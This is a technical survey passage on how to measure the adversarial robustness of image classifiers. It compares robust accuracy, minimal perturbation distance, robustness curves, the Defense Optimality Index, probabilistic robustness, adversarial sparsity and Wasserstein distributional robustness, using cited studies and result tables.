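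Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give a starker example with two classifiers. One resists every change up to just below the budget on every input, while the other has no robustness at all. Both have a robust accuracy of 0%, so only their distances distinguish them. They note that researchers still rarely report distances, and software may be part of the reason. In the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, they found that every variant of PGD used its full budget instead of stopping when the label changed, and that the toolbox's DeepFool did not find particularly small changes. Their own baseline repeats small PGD steps and stops at the first error.

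In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues give a different reason for calling robust accuracy at a preset level "a bad metric to measure robustness". When the budget is much larger than the distance to the nearest error, the allowed region contains infinitely many harmful changes. Some alter a few pixels a lot and others alter many pixels slightly, and each attack tends to find its own kind, so an evaluation needs many different attacks to cover every kind reliably. There may also be several smallest changes, but they all have the same size, so the distance does not depend on which one an attack finds. This argument holds for the true smallest distance but is weaker for estimates of it, because an attack can still settle on a part of the boundary that is not the nearest, as DeepFool did.

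Liang and colleagues also show that a budget set without first looking at distances can be too large to distinguish similar networks. Earlier researchers had proposed a limit of 0.5 for a measure that compares images by a neural network's internal features. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained to resist such attacks on 85 ImageNet images, and for every image they found an error far inside that limit. The network's accuracy at 0.5 is therefore zero, as it would be for any somewhat better or worse network.

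### Curves that cross

If one model's curve lay above another's at every budget, any budget would rank the two correctly. Risse and colleagues set out to show that the curves often cross. They took five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, each trained by a different published method, and attacked them at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They reported error rates, which the table converts to robust accuracy.

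| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training against a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. It falls behind the last method in the table by only one percentage point, but its reversal with training against a provable bound is too large to dismiss. Adversarial training leads that method by 5 points at 1/255, then trails it by 11 points at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that published work uses for CIFAR-10.

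Liang and colleagues suggest viewing the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy the same way. A conventionally trained network is best at a budget of zero, an adversarially trained one is best at the usual budget, and their curves cross somewhere in between.

Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no general limit on the number of such crossings. For any two finite sets of budgets with no members in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

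The proof needs only points on a line. Each classifier labels everything to the right of its threshold as class 1. The two thresholds lie far apart, with all class-0 points to the left of both and all class-1 points to the right of both. Within the relevant budgets, the left classifier can then fail only on class-0 points and the right one only on class-1 points. Each classifier's curve therefore depends on its own set of points, which the designer can place freely. In an example with nine inputs, one class-0 point lies 0.5 from the left threshold and two lie 2.5 from it, two class-1 points lie 1.5 from the right threshold and two lie 3.5 from it, and the remaining two inputs are out of reach. At budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left classifier fails on 1, 1, 3 and 3 inputs and the right one on 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the classifier with fewer failures changes at each step.

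The theorem shows that a ranking of models at one budget, or even at ten, does not in general guarantee the same ranking at untested budgets. It gives no reason to expect curves like these from real networks. In real networks, the nearest thing to model A's sudden drop is the bend that Risse and colleagues saw close to the training budget on two of their data sets. They point out that plotting the curve can reveal such a bend but cannot prevent it.

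For larger and more recent networks, the best evidence is from Scionis and colleagues. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images per model and norm, and ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places across these rankings, and under $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, all 10 moved at least two.

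Rankings can exaggerate the differences between models, however. At the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the models ranked fifth to fourteenth lie within about eight percentage points of one another, so modest differences in slope can reorder them. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained specifically against $\ell_2$ changes, and a mixture of training aims makes differently shaped curves more likely. Under $\ell_\infty$, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models, both for ImageNet, whose order reversed only at budgets above the reference value. Much of the reordering in that norm therefore probably happens below the reference budget, where ordinary accuracy still strongly affects the result.

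### The Defense Optimality Index

A curve is harder to put on a leaderboard than a number. Scionis and colleagues propose to reduce it to one with the Defense Optimality Index, which compares each model with an imaginary best one. For every input, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves:

$$d^{*}(x) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} d(x; f)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the pool of models. The curve that belongs to these distances is the defense frontier, and the index is a model's area divided by the frontier's area:

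$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that no other model in the pool does better on any input. In the ten-input example, B has the larger distance everywhere except on input 6, where A's distance is 9 and B's is 7. B's distances add up to 94, so the frontier distances add up to 96. A's total is 59, so its index is 59/96, or about 61%, and B's is 94/96, or about 98%.

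Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends beyond that point, so each area equals the full mean distance. Because the denominator is the same for every model, the index ranks models in a given norm in the same order as their mean distances, but on a scale from 0 to 1.

How much difference this makes depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, the index and the strongest ensemble's robust accuracy at 8/255 give almost the same order, and no robust model moves more than two places. Accuracy at that one budget is therefore mostly enough for choosing among these networks. Ranking by the index moves a network by Gowal and colleagues from third to first and swaps two pairs of neighbours. Each reversal means that the two models' curves cross, since a model that trails at 8/255 can have the larger area only if it leads at some other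 budget.

Under $\ell_2$, ranking models by the index gives a different order from ranking them at the standard budget of 0.5. A model by Jiang and colleagues, trained against $\ell_1$ perturbations, rises from fourteenth of 20 to third. One by Maini and colleagues, trained against three norms together, rises from fifteenth to seventh. On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, the model that leads by a tenth of a point at a budget of 4/255 drops to fourth when the ranking uses the whole robustness curve.

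### Rankings across norms

Even a measure that covers every budget requires choosing a norm. Scionis and colleagues computed the index in all four common norms, including $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, for which RobustBench has no rankings. The table shows how six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models ranked in each norm.

| Model | Norm used in training | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
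| Gowal and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade, first model | $\ell_\infty$ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade, second model | $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang and colleagues | $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong and colleagues | $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini and colleagues | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The model that resists $\ell_\infty$ changes best is in the lower half for every other norm. The two models by Rade share an architecture but were trained against different norms, and the one trained against $\ell_2$ changes is well ahead in three of the four norms. The model by Maini and colleagues, which was trained against several norms at once, ranks near the top for sparse changes but lower under $\ell_\infty$. Differences between norms are smaller on ImageNet, where all 10 models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and the same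 five take the top five places in each of the other three norms.

Some dependence on the norm is unavoidable even for linear classifiers. Risse and colleagues proved that changing the $\ell_p$ norm only stretches or squeezes a linear classifier's curve. For example, every $\ell_\infty$ distance is 5/7 of the $\ell_2$ distance for a classifier with weights $(3, 4)$, while the two distances are equal for one with weights $(5, 0)$. Two such classifiers can therefore be equally robust in $\ell_2$ but clearly different in $\ell_\infty$. Their curves may also cross in one norm but not in another.

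A mean distance therefore avoids the arbitrary choice of a budget but still depends on an arbitrary choice of norm. The norm matters more on CIFAR-10, where switching between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ moved the network by Gowal and colleagues by 15 places, while switching between a budget of 8/255 and the whole $\ell_\infty$ curve moved it by two.

### What a single area hides

Two curves with very different shapes can have the same area under them. If every input of one model has a distance of 5, and half the inputs of another have a distance of 0 and half a distance of 10, both models have a mean distance of 5. At a budget of 4, however, the first model is right on every input and the second on only half. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is strong at small or large budgets, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their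 purpose.

The same weakness lets large distances on some inputs offset a model's ordinary mistakes on others. For example, the heavily penalised linear classifier from 2013 had the largest average distance in its group, even though it misclassified one in five test digits before any attack.

The Defense Optimality Index also depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a third model joins A and B. It has a distance of 40 on input 10 and misclassifies every other input, but it still raises the frontier's total from 96 to 116. A's index falls from 61% to 51% and B's from 98% to 81%, although neither model has changed. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their pool so that later models face the same frontier. Even without a fixed pool, a new model would rescale all the old scores by the same factor, so their order would not change.

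An index that compares whole curves can reverse the ranking of two models when a third is added. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) fits smooth curves to results under random noise and scores each model by the share of the noise range over which it beats another model, averaged over all the others. If one model beats a second over 60% of the range, they score 60% and 40%. When a near-copy of the first model that is slightly better everywhere is added, the first model's score drops to 30%, because it never beats the copy. The second stays at about 40% and overtakes it. An index based on areas avoids this by also counting how far ahead a model is.

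It is harder to say whether large distances should count in a model's favour. If model B's distance on input 10 rose from 20/255 to 200/255, that one image would nearly triple the model's mean distance, from 9.4/255 to 27.4/255. Yet changing every colour value by 200/255 can turn most pictures into something else, so a model should not be expected to keep the same label.

Measurements by Risse and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the perturbation size for which a classifier should get credit. In each of several data sets, they looked for the two closest inputs with different correct labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the $\ell_\infty$ distance between them was 0.88 in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. They infer that a classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness at about these distances. Strictly, the conflict begins at half these distances, because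 any label a model gives to an image midway between the two will be wrong for at least one of them. The halfway point is at 0.135, or about 34/255, for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs, where a budget of 8/255 is only just below it. For MNIST, it is at 0.44, well above the customary budget of 0.3.

These limits come from the single closest pair in each data set. They don't describe typical images, whose distances could be larger without any conflict. But they show that the sensible range of budgets differs between data sets, and that the area under a robustness curve with no upper limit on the budget includes budgets at which robustness is no longer a reasonable demand.

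The simplest fix is to measure the area under the robustness curve only up to a chosen budget, which is the same as capping each distance at that budget. With a cap of 8, A's mean distance is 5.4 and B's is 6.4. Someone has to choose the cap, but the result depends on it far less abruptly than robust accuracy depends on the budget. Raising the cap from 8 to 10 changes the means to 5.9 and 7.2, so B stays ahead, whereas raising the budget from 8 to 10 reverses the ranking by robust accuracy.

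Seen this way, the dispute is about how much weight to give each budget. Robust accuracy at 8/255 puts all the weight on one budget, which suits a defender who knows the attacker's limit or a benchmark whose entrants all target the same budget. A capped area weights every budget up to the cap equally, as if the attacker were equally likely to have any of them. Against such an attacker, model A would classify 67.5% of inputs correctly and model B 80%.

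## The case for counting: how many perturbations cause an error

Neither the minimal distance nor robust accuracy measures how many harmful changes surround an input. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every input. A strong attack finds one of the remaining 1%, so robust accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence. A defence that removed every harmful change around half the inputs and none around the rest could score 50%.

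Olivier and Raj conclude that robust accuracy favours defences that work completely on some inputs over defences that work partly on all of them. They think a partial defence may still be useful where harmful perturbations are harder to craft than on research data sets, or alongside another defence that removes a different subset of them. If a defence removes 99% of harmful perturbations, the distance to the nearest one may not reflect the improvement either, because the nearest may be among the 1% that remain.

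### Probabilistic robustness

One way to count is to sample. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change drawn from a stated distribution $\omega$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = y\Big]$$

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure as the probability of failure, which is one minus probabilistic robustness. If $\omega$ is uniform over the allowed changes, the failure probability is the share of their volume that causes errors. The 99% defence now improves the score. If 2% of the volume around an input caused errors before the defence, 0.02% does afterwards, and probabilistic robustness rises from 98% to 99.98%.

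A model's score can be the average of this probability over the test inputs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) prefer to set a threshold for each input. Their quantile accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of the random changes. With $\rho = 0.01$, an input counts if the model classifies it correctly under at least 99% of them.

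Both scores depend on the noise distribution. In *PRBench*, a benchmark for this kind of robustness, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network at a noise radius of 0.12, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its probabilistic robustness was 47.1% under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian noise. A score quoted without its noise distribution is therefore as incomplete as robust accuracy quoted without a norm and a budget.

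### From noise to distance

For a flat decision boundary, the failure probability under Gaussian noise follows directly from the distance. Suppose the boundary is at an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ from the input, and the noise adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ input values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation. The model fails if this number exceeds $r$, which has probability

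$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$.

The dimension $n$ does not appear in this formula, but it affects the size of the noise. The squares of $n$ independent values add up, so the noise has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a boundary at $r = 0.5$, a failure rate of 1% requires $r/\sigma = 2.33$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.215 and the noise has a norm of about 11.9. Random noise almost 24 times as large as the smallest harmful change therefore causes an error only 1% of the time. Random noise with a norm of 0.5, equal to the smallest harmful change, has a failure probability of about $10^{-669}$.

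This square-root-of-dimension gap comes from the same cancellation that makes random pixel changes much weaker than deliberate ones in a linear model. Because of the gap, a model can have probabilistic robustness indistinguishable from 100% even when an adversarial example lies well within the budget.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula in reverse to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network made 1% errors, calculated how far away a flat boundary would be, and then searched for the nearest error with PGD. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance they found was close to the prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as expected from the error rate in noise, and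 that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

The prediction can be badly wrong for a single image. In one case, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were labelled "miniature poodle", which implied an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024.

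A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to a boundary of any shape. If a fraction $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median equals this bound when the boundary is flat. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, although the copies are typically 5.5 away from the original image. Raising that median to 0.5 would require an error rate of at most 3 in 10 million.

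The theorem holds for every classifier, but it concerns the noisy copies, so the original image could still be far from any error. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by classifying each image by a vote over its noisy copies, which turns the link between noise and distance into a guarantee.

Ford and colleagues also propose testing new defences on images with Gaussian noise, a check that takes little compute. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. But a defence can fail this check and still work. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small adversarial changes but does no better in noise than an ordinary network.

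### Estimating rare failures

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability $p$ is to draw $N$ random perturbations and count the failures. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that takes about $10^8$ draws per image.

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. They track the margin by which the best wrong logit exceeds the correct one. It is negative while the prediction is correct and reaches zero at a failure. The method works as follows:

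1. Draw, for example, 10,000 random changes and set a level that the top 10% of margins reach.
2. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The rule for accepting steps keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to changes above the level.
4. Set a higher level at the new top 10%, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

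The failure probability is the product of the fractions of samples that survived each stage. A probability of $10^{-6}$ takes six stages if one in ten samples survives each. If the samples at each stage were independent, about 5,400 per stage, or about 32,000 in all, would be enough to estimate the probability to the same 10% accuracy.

Real copies start out identical and need many steps to spread out. In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps for each, or about 10 million network evaluations per stage. At a failure rate of $10^{-6}$, splitting needs about 60 million evaluations in total, which is not far below the number for plain sampling. But each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds only one stage to splitting, while it multiplies the evaluations for plain sampling by ten. At $10^{-12}$, splitting needs about 120 million evaluations and plain sampling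 needs $10^{14}$.

The method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight of the 172, while splitting found a failure for every one, typically in about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. If a property cannot fail, the levels never reach zero, so the method stops once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Stopping this way provides statistical evidence that the property is safe but does not prove it.

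*PROVEN* (2018) extends existing worst-case verification methods to bound the failure probability under Gaussian or independent bounded noise. It does this without sampling and with almost no extra computation.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

All these estimates need a noise distribution, and in practice people rarely know the right one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore take the lowest score over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible distributions:

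$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = y\Big]$$

Averaged over inputs, probabilistic robustness under the worst distribution in the set provably lies between robust accuracy and the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one change, the worst of them always produces a harmful change when there is one, and the measure becomes robust accuracy. The choice of set therefore determines how closely the noise resembles an adversarial attack.

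Their estimator searches over mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small neural network sets the position, spread and weight of each, and is trained so that the resulting noise lowers the classifier's margin. The table gives results for one architecture, ResNet-18, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, as percentages of the images it classified correctly without noise.

| Data set | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
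|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.02% |

The learned noise is only the worst that the search found, so the true minimum may be lower. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, noise that could adapt to each image left 84.2% of predictions correct, while fixed noise left only 73.3%. Adaptive noise should do at least as much harm as fixed noise, which suggests that the search missed more harmful adaptive noise.

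### Training against the worst few per cent

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training sacrifices too much accuracy to guard against rare changes. They instead train on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of random changes. With 100 random changes and $\rho = 0.05$, this is the mean of the five highest losses. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and shrinking $\rho$ towards zero approaches the worst case.

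Their theoretical argument for counting is a proof about linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes. The accuracy lost by resisting all but a fraction $\rho$ of changes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however small $\rho$ is, while the accuracy lost by resisting every change does not shrink.

On CIFAR-10 with uniform changes of up to 8/255, their network classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.4% for adversarial training. It also classified 88.6% of images correctly under at least 99% of the random changes, compared with 82.3% for adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, however, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training.

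Zhang and colleagues reached a different ranking in PRBench, which covers 229 models, seven data sets and 13 training methods. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The two probabilistic robustness columns and the quantile accuracy column cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The last column multiplies quantile accuracy by ordinary accuracy to express it as a share of all test images.

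| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.12 | Correct under 99% of changes, radius 0.03 | Same, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 94.9 | 89.4 |
| Tail risk | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 82.2 |
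| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 98.2 | 84.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves both kinds of robustness, while training on random noise improves only one. The hybrid method, a form of adversarial training, also improves both. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the result surrounded by the largest region of errors. This takes 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for uniform noise. Noise-based methods keep more ordinary accuracy and have a smaller gap between training and test robustness.

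The choice of denominator explains part of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who count all test images. Their formula requires the correct label, so an image whose wrong prediction survives noise counts as a failure and lowers the score. This addresses the objection of Zhang and colleagues, who call counting all images a possible inconsistency because such a prediction is not a success. Over all images, training with uniform noise does best at a radius of 0.03, and adversarial training does worse than even ordinary training. This comparison matters more to someone who wants to know how often a model will be right in mild noise.

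At a radius of 0.12, the denominator no longer changes the result. Adversarial training keeps about 80% of all predictions correct, compared with 66% for uniform noise.

Zhang and colleagues propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) provides some evidence against it. Its method samples adversarial examples and gives slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. With a large network on CIFAR-100, the method reached 67.1% probabilistic robustness at the heaviest noise tested, compared with 59.0% for standard adversarial training. At the lightest noise, the two methods were only 0.2 points apart. The new method also had lower accuracy under PGD, at 17.3% compared with 24.0%.

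### Attackers do not sample at random

Attackers who can follow a gradient have no reason to draw changes at random. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and colleagues tested withstood 99.3% of uniform random changes within 8/255, but a ten-step PGD attack left only 6.3% of its predictions correct. Accuracy under attack matters more to a security engineer. Even an attacker who guesses at random can keep trying. If one change in a million causes an error, a million independent guesses have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

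Webb and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are when the adversary is effective. Harmful changes may have a total probability of zero, in which case no amount of sampling would find them.

The case for measuring how many perturbations cause an error rests on residual risk, the risk that remains after every practical precaution. A network that recognises objects on the road will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, and it will probably be too large to verify formally. Its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy, and it helps to know whether failures are rarer than some acceptable rate. Robust accuracy can be needlessly pessimistic when failures come from sensor noise or vibration rather than from an attacker choosing the worst case.

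An acceptable failure rate for the model still has to be translated into an acceptable rate for the whole system. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, treats this as one of the challenges in using such evidence for safety assurance. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of one in a million per picture means a failure about every nine hours. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds to one wrong label. The argument from residual risk is convincing for accidental noise of a known kind, but it doesn't answer the security objection.

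### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj keep the attacker but restrict where it can search. They consider only changes that use the whole budget. The search region starts as a single random change and grows until it contains one that causes an error. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the average size of the region at that point, so higher sparsity means that harmful changes are harder to find.

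- For $\ell_2$, they pick a random direction and allow all changes of length $\varepsilon$ within an angle $\alpha$ of it. These changes form a spherical cap, like the area around a pole on a globe. Sparsity is the smallest angle that includes a harmful change, averaged over directions.
- For $\ell_\infty$, they move every input value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, which picks one corner of a hypercube. They then let the attacker choose the sign of the change for $m$ randomly selected values. Sparsity is the smallest $m$ that allows a harmful change, again averaged over random choices.

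They estimate the angle by binary search, using a version of PGD that returns to the cap after every step. If the attack succeeds with a cap of 90°, they try 45°; if it fails, they try 135°. Ten rounds of this search reduce the uncertainty to less than a fifth of a degree. They average over 100 directions, which takes a few seconds per image on a ResNet-18.

The $\ell_\infty$ version has a simple link to the number of harmful corners. Of the hypercube's $2^n$ corners, the attacker can reach $2^m$, a fraction of $2^{m-n}$. If $k$ harmful corners are scattered at random, the attacker can expect to reach one when $k \cdot 2^{m-n}$ is about 1, which gives

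$$m \approx n - \log_2 k$$

Olivier and Raj prove that the expected sparsity lies between a quarter of this value and this value plus about 1.6. Halving the number of harmful corners adds roughly 1 to the sparsity, and removing 99% of them adds only about 6.6.

But real errors cluster, which can change the count enormously. Olivier and Raj measured an $\ell_\infty$ sparsity of 277 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. If the harmful corners were scattered at random, about one corner in $2^{277}$, or one in $10^{83}$, would be harmful. With a flat boundary and equal weight on every input value, the same sparsity would mean about 3 in 10 million.

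In $\ell_2$, a flat boundary at distance $r$ gives a sparsity of almost exactly $\arcsin(r/\varepsilon)$, so sparsity adds information beyond the distance only where the boundary curves. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that comparing models by sparsity assumes that the models' error regions have similar local sizes.

They used the measure on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 that all have zero robust accuracy at budgets of 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. The first group below alters images before classifying them. The second changes the training images but does not use adversarial training. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, Mixup blends two images, and RICAP joins pieces of four images.

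| Method | Accuracy without attack | $\ell_2$ sparsity (radians) | $\ell_\infty$ sparsity (input values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74.0% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |
| Cropping and resizing | 93.7% | 0.225 | 64.0 |
| CutMix | 94.6% | 0.185 | 50.8 |
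| Mixup | 93.8% | 0.157 | 71.1 |
| RICAP | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

None of the "broken" defences in the first group raises $\ell_2$ sparsity, which agrees with Ford and colleagues, who found no improvement in Gaussian noise. In $\ell_\infty$, JPEG compression raises sparsity by 24.1, spatial smoothing by 20.9, and smoothing combined with squeezing by 29.8. Olivier and Raj conclude that these defences remove some harmful perturbations and should not be dismissed as mere gradient masking.

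This conclusion depends on the strength of the attack. A constrained attack that misses harmful changes makes the required region look larger than it is, just as a weak attack inflates robust accuracy. Olivier and Raj had to approximate the gradients of all three defences, so some of the gain could still come from masking. The defences with clear gains also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 14 points.

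The results for data augmentation don't have these problems, since the image reaches the network unaltered. RICAP nearly doubles $\ell_\infty$ sparsity and also improves ordinary accuracy, but CutMix lowers $\ell_\infty$ sparsity and Mixup lowers $\ell_2$ sparsity. Even RICAP's sparsity is far below that of adversarial training, which reaches 0.553 in $\ell_2$ and 277 in $\ell_\infty$.

Sparsity is less useful for ranking strong models. The network with an $\ell_\infty$ sparsity of 277 has a robust accuracy of 47.2%, while a much larger one by Rebuffi and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 65.8% but a sparsity of 202. Olivier and Raj average only over inputs that still have an adversarial example. A better defence probably secures the easiest of these inputs first, which removes them from the average and lowers it. Olivier and Raj recommend keeping accuracy as the main benchmark for strong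 defences and using sparsity during research, where it can detect progress that has not yet made any input fully safe.

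## The case for a budget spread over the data: distributional robustness

Robust accuracy, minimal distance and adversarial sparsity all treat each input separately. Distributional robustness instead limits the average change over the whole data set. Its score, distributional robust accuracy, is the lowest accuracy an attacker can force within that limit.

Researchers usually express the limit as a Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another. A test set of ten inputs is like ten equal piles of sand, each at its own point in input space. Moving sand costs the amount moved times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance between two arrangements is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other. The general form has an order $p$:

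$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ is the altered one, and $\pi$ is a plan for how much mass to move from each $x$ to each $x'$. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) assigns an infinite transport cost to any move that changes the correct label, and most later work on classifiers does the same.

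*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) considers a different threat model. It uses the Wasserstein distance within a single image to measure how far an attacker moves brightness between pixels.

### The order of the distance

The order $p$ determines how freely an attacker can shift the budget between inputs. With a budget of 4 and ten inputs, an attacker who alters only one input can move it by 40 if $p = 1$, by 12.6 if $p = 2$, and by 4 if $p = \infty$. Large changes use more of the budget at higher orders, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest change counts. Every input then has its own limit of $\varepsilon$, and the score is ordinary robust accuracy.

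Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe $p$ as an index of flexibility between images, while the norm controls flexibility between pixels. An attack that changes no input by more than $\varepsilon$ also keeps the average within $\varepsilon$, so a finite $p$ allows every such attack and others as well. Distributional robust accuracy is therefore never higher than robust accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$, and is lowest at $p = 1$.

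### Breaking the cheapest inputs first

Once the minimal distances are known, the worst case is easy to calculate. The attacker gains nothing by moving an input only part of the way to its nearest error, or by moving it further than that. Each input therefore has a price, $d(x_i)^p$, and breaking any of them lowers accuracy by the same $1/N$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that this is a fractional knapsack problem, in which a buyer with limited money can also buy parts of items:

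$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{0 \le v_i \le 1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, d(x_i)^p \le \varepsilon^p$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of input $i$ that the attacker moves to an error. The attacker's best strategy is to start with the inputs that take the least budget to break and continue until the budget runs out.

For model A in the ten-input example, an average budget of 4 with $p = 1$ gives the attacker 40 units in total. Input 1 is already misclassified, so it needs none of them. Inputs 2 to 5 use 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, which leaves 26. Two of the inputs at distance 9 use 18 of these, and the last 8 units cover 8/9 of a third input at that distance. The attacker has broken 7.89 inputs out of ten, so accuracy is 21.1%. With $p = 2$, each input uses units equal to its squared distance, and the total budget is $10 \times 4^2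 = 160$.

| Model and budget | Fixed budget ($p = \infty$) | $p = 2$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4 | 60% | 36.9% | 21.1% |
| B, 4 | 90% | 49.8% | 33.3% |
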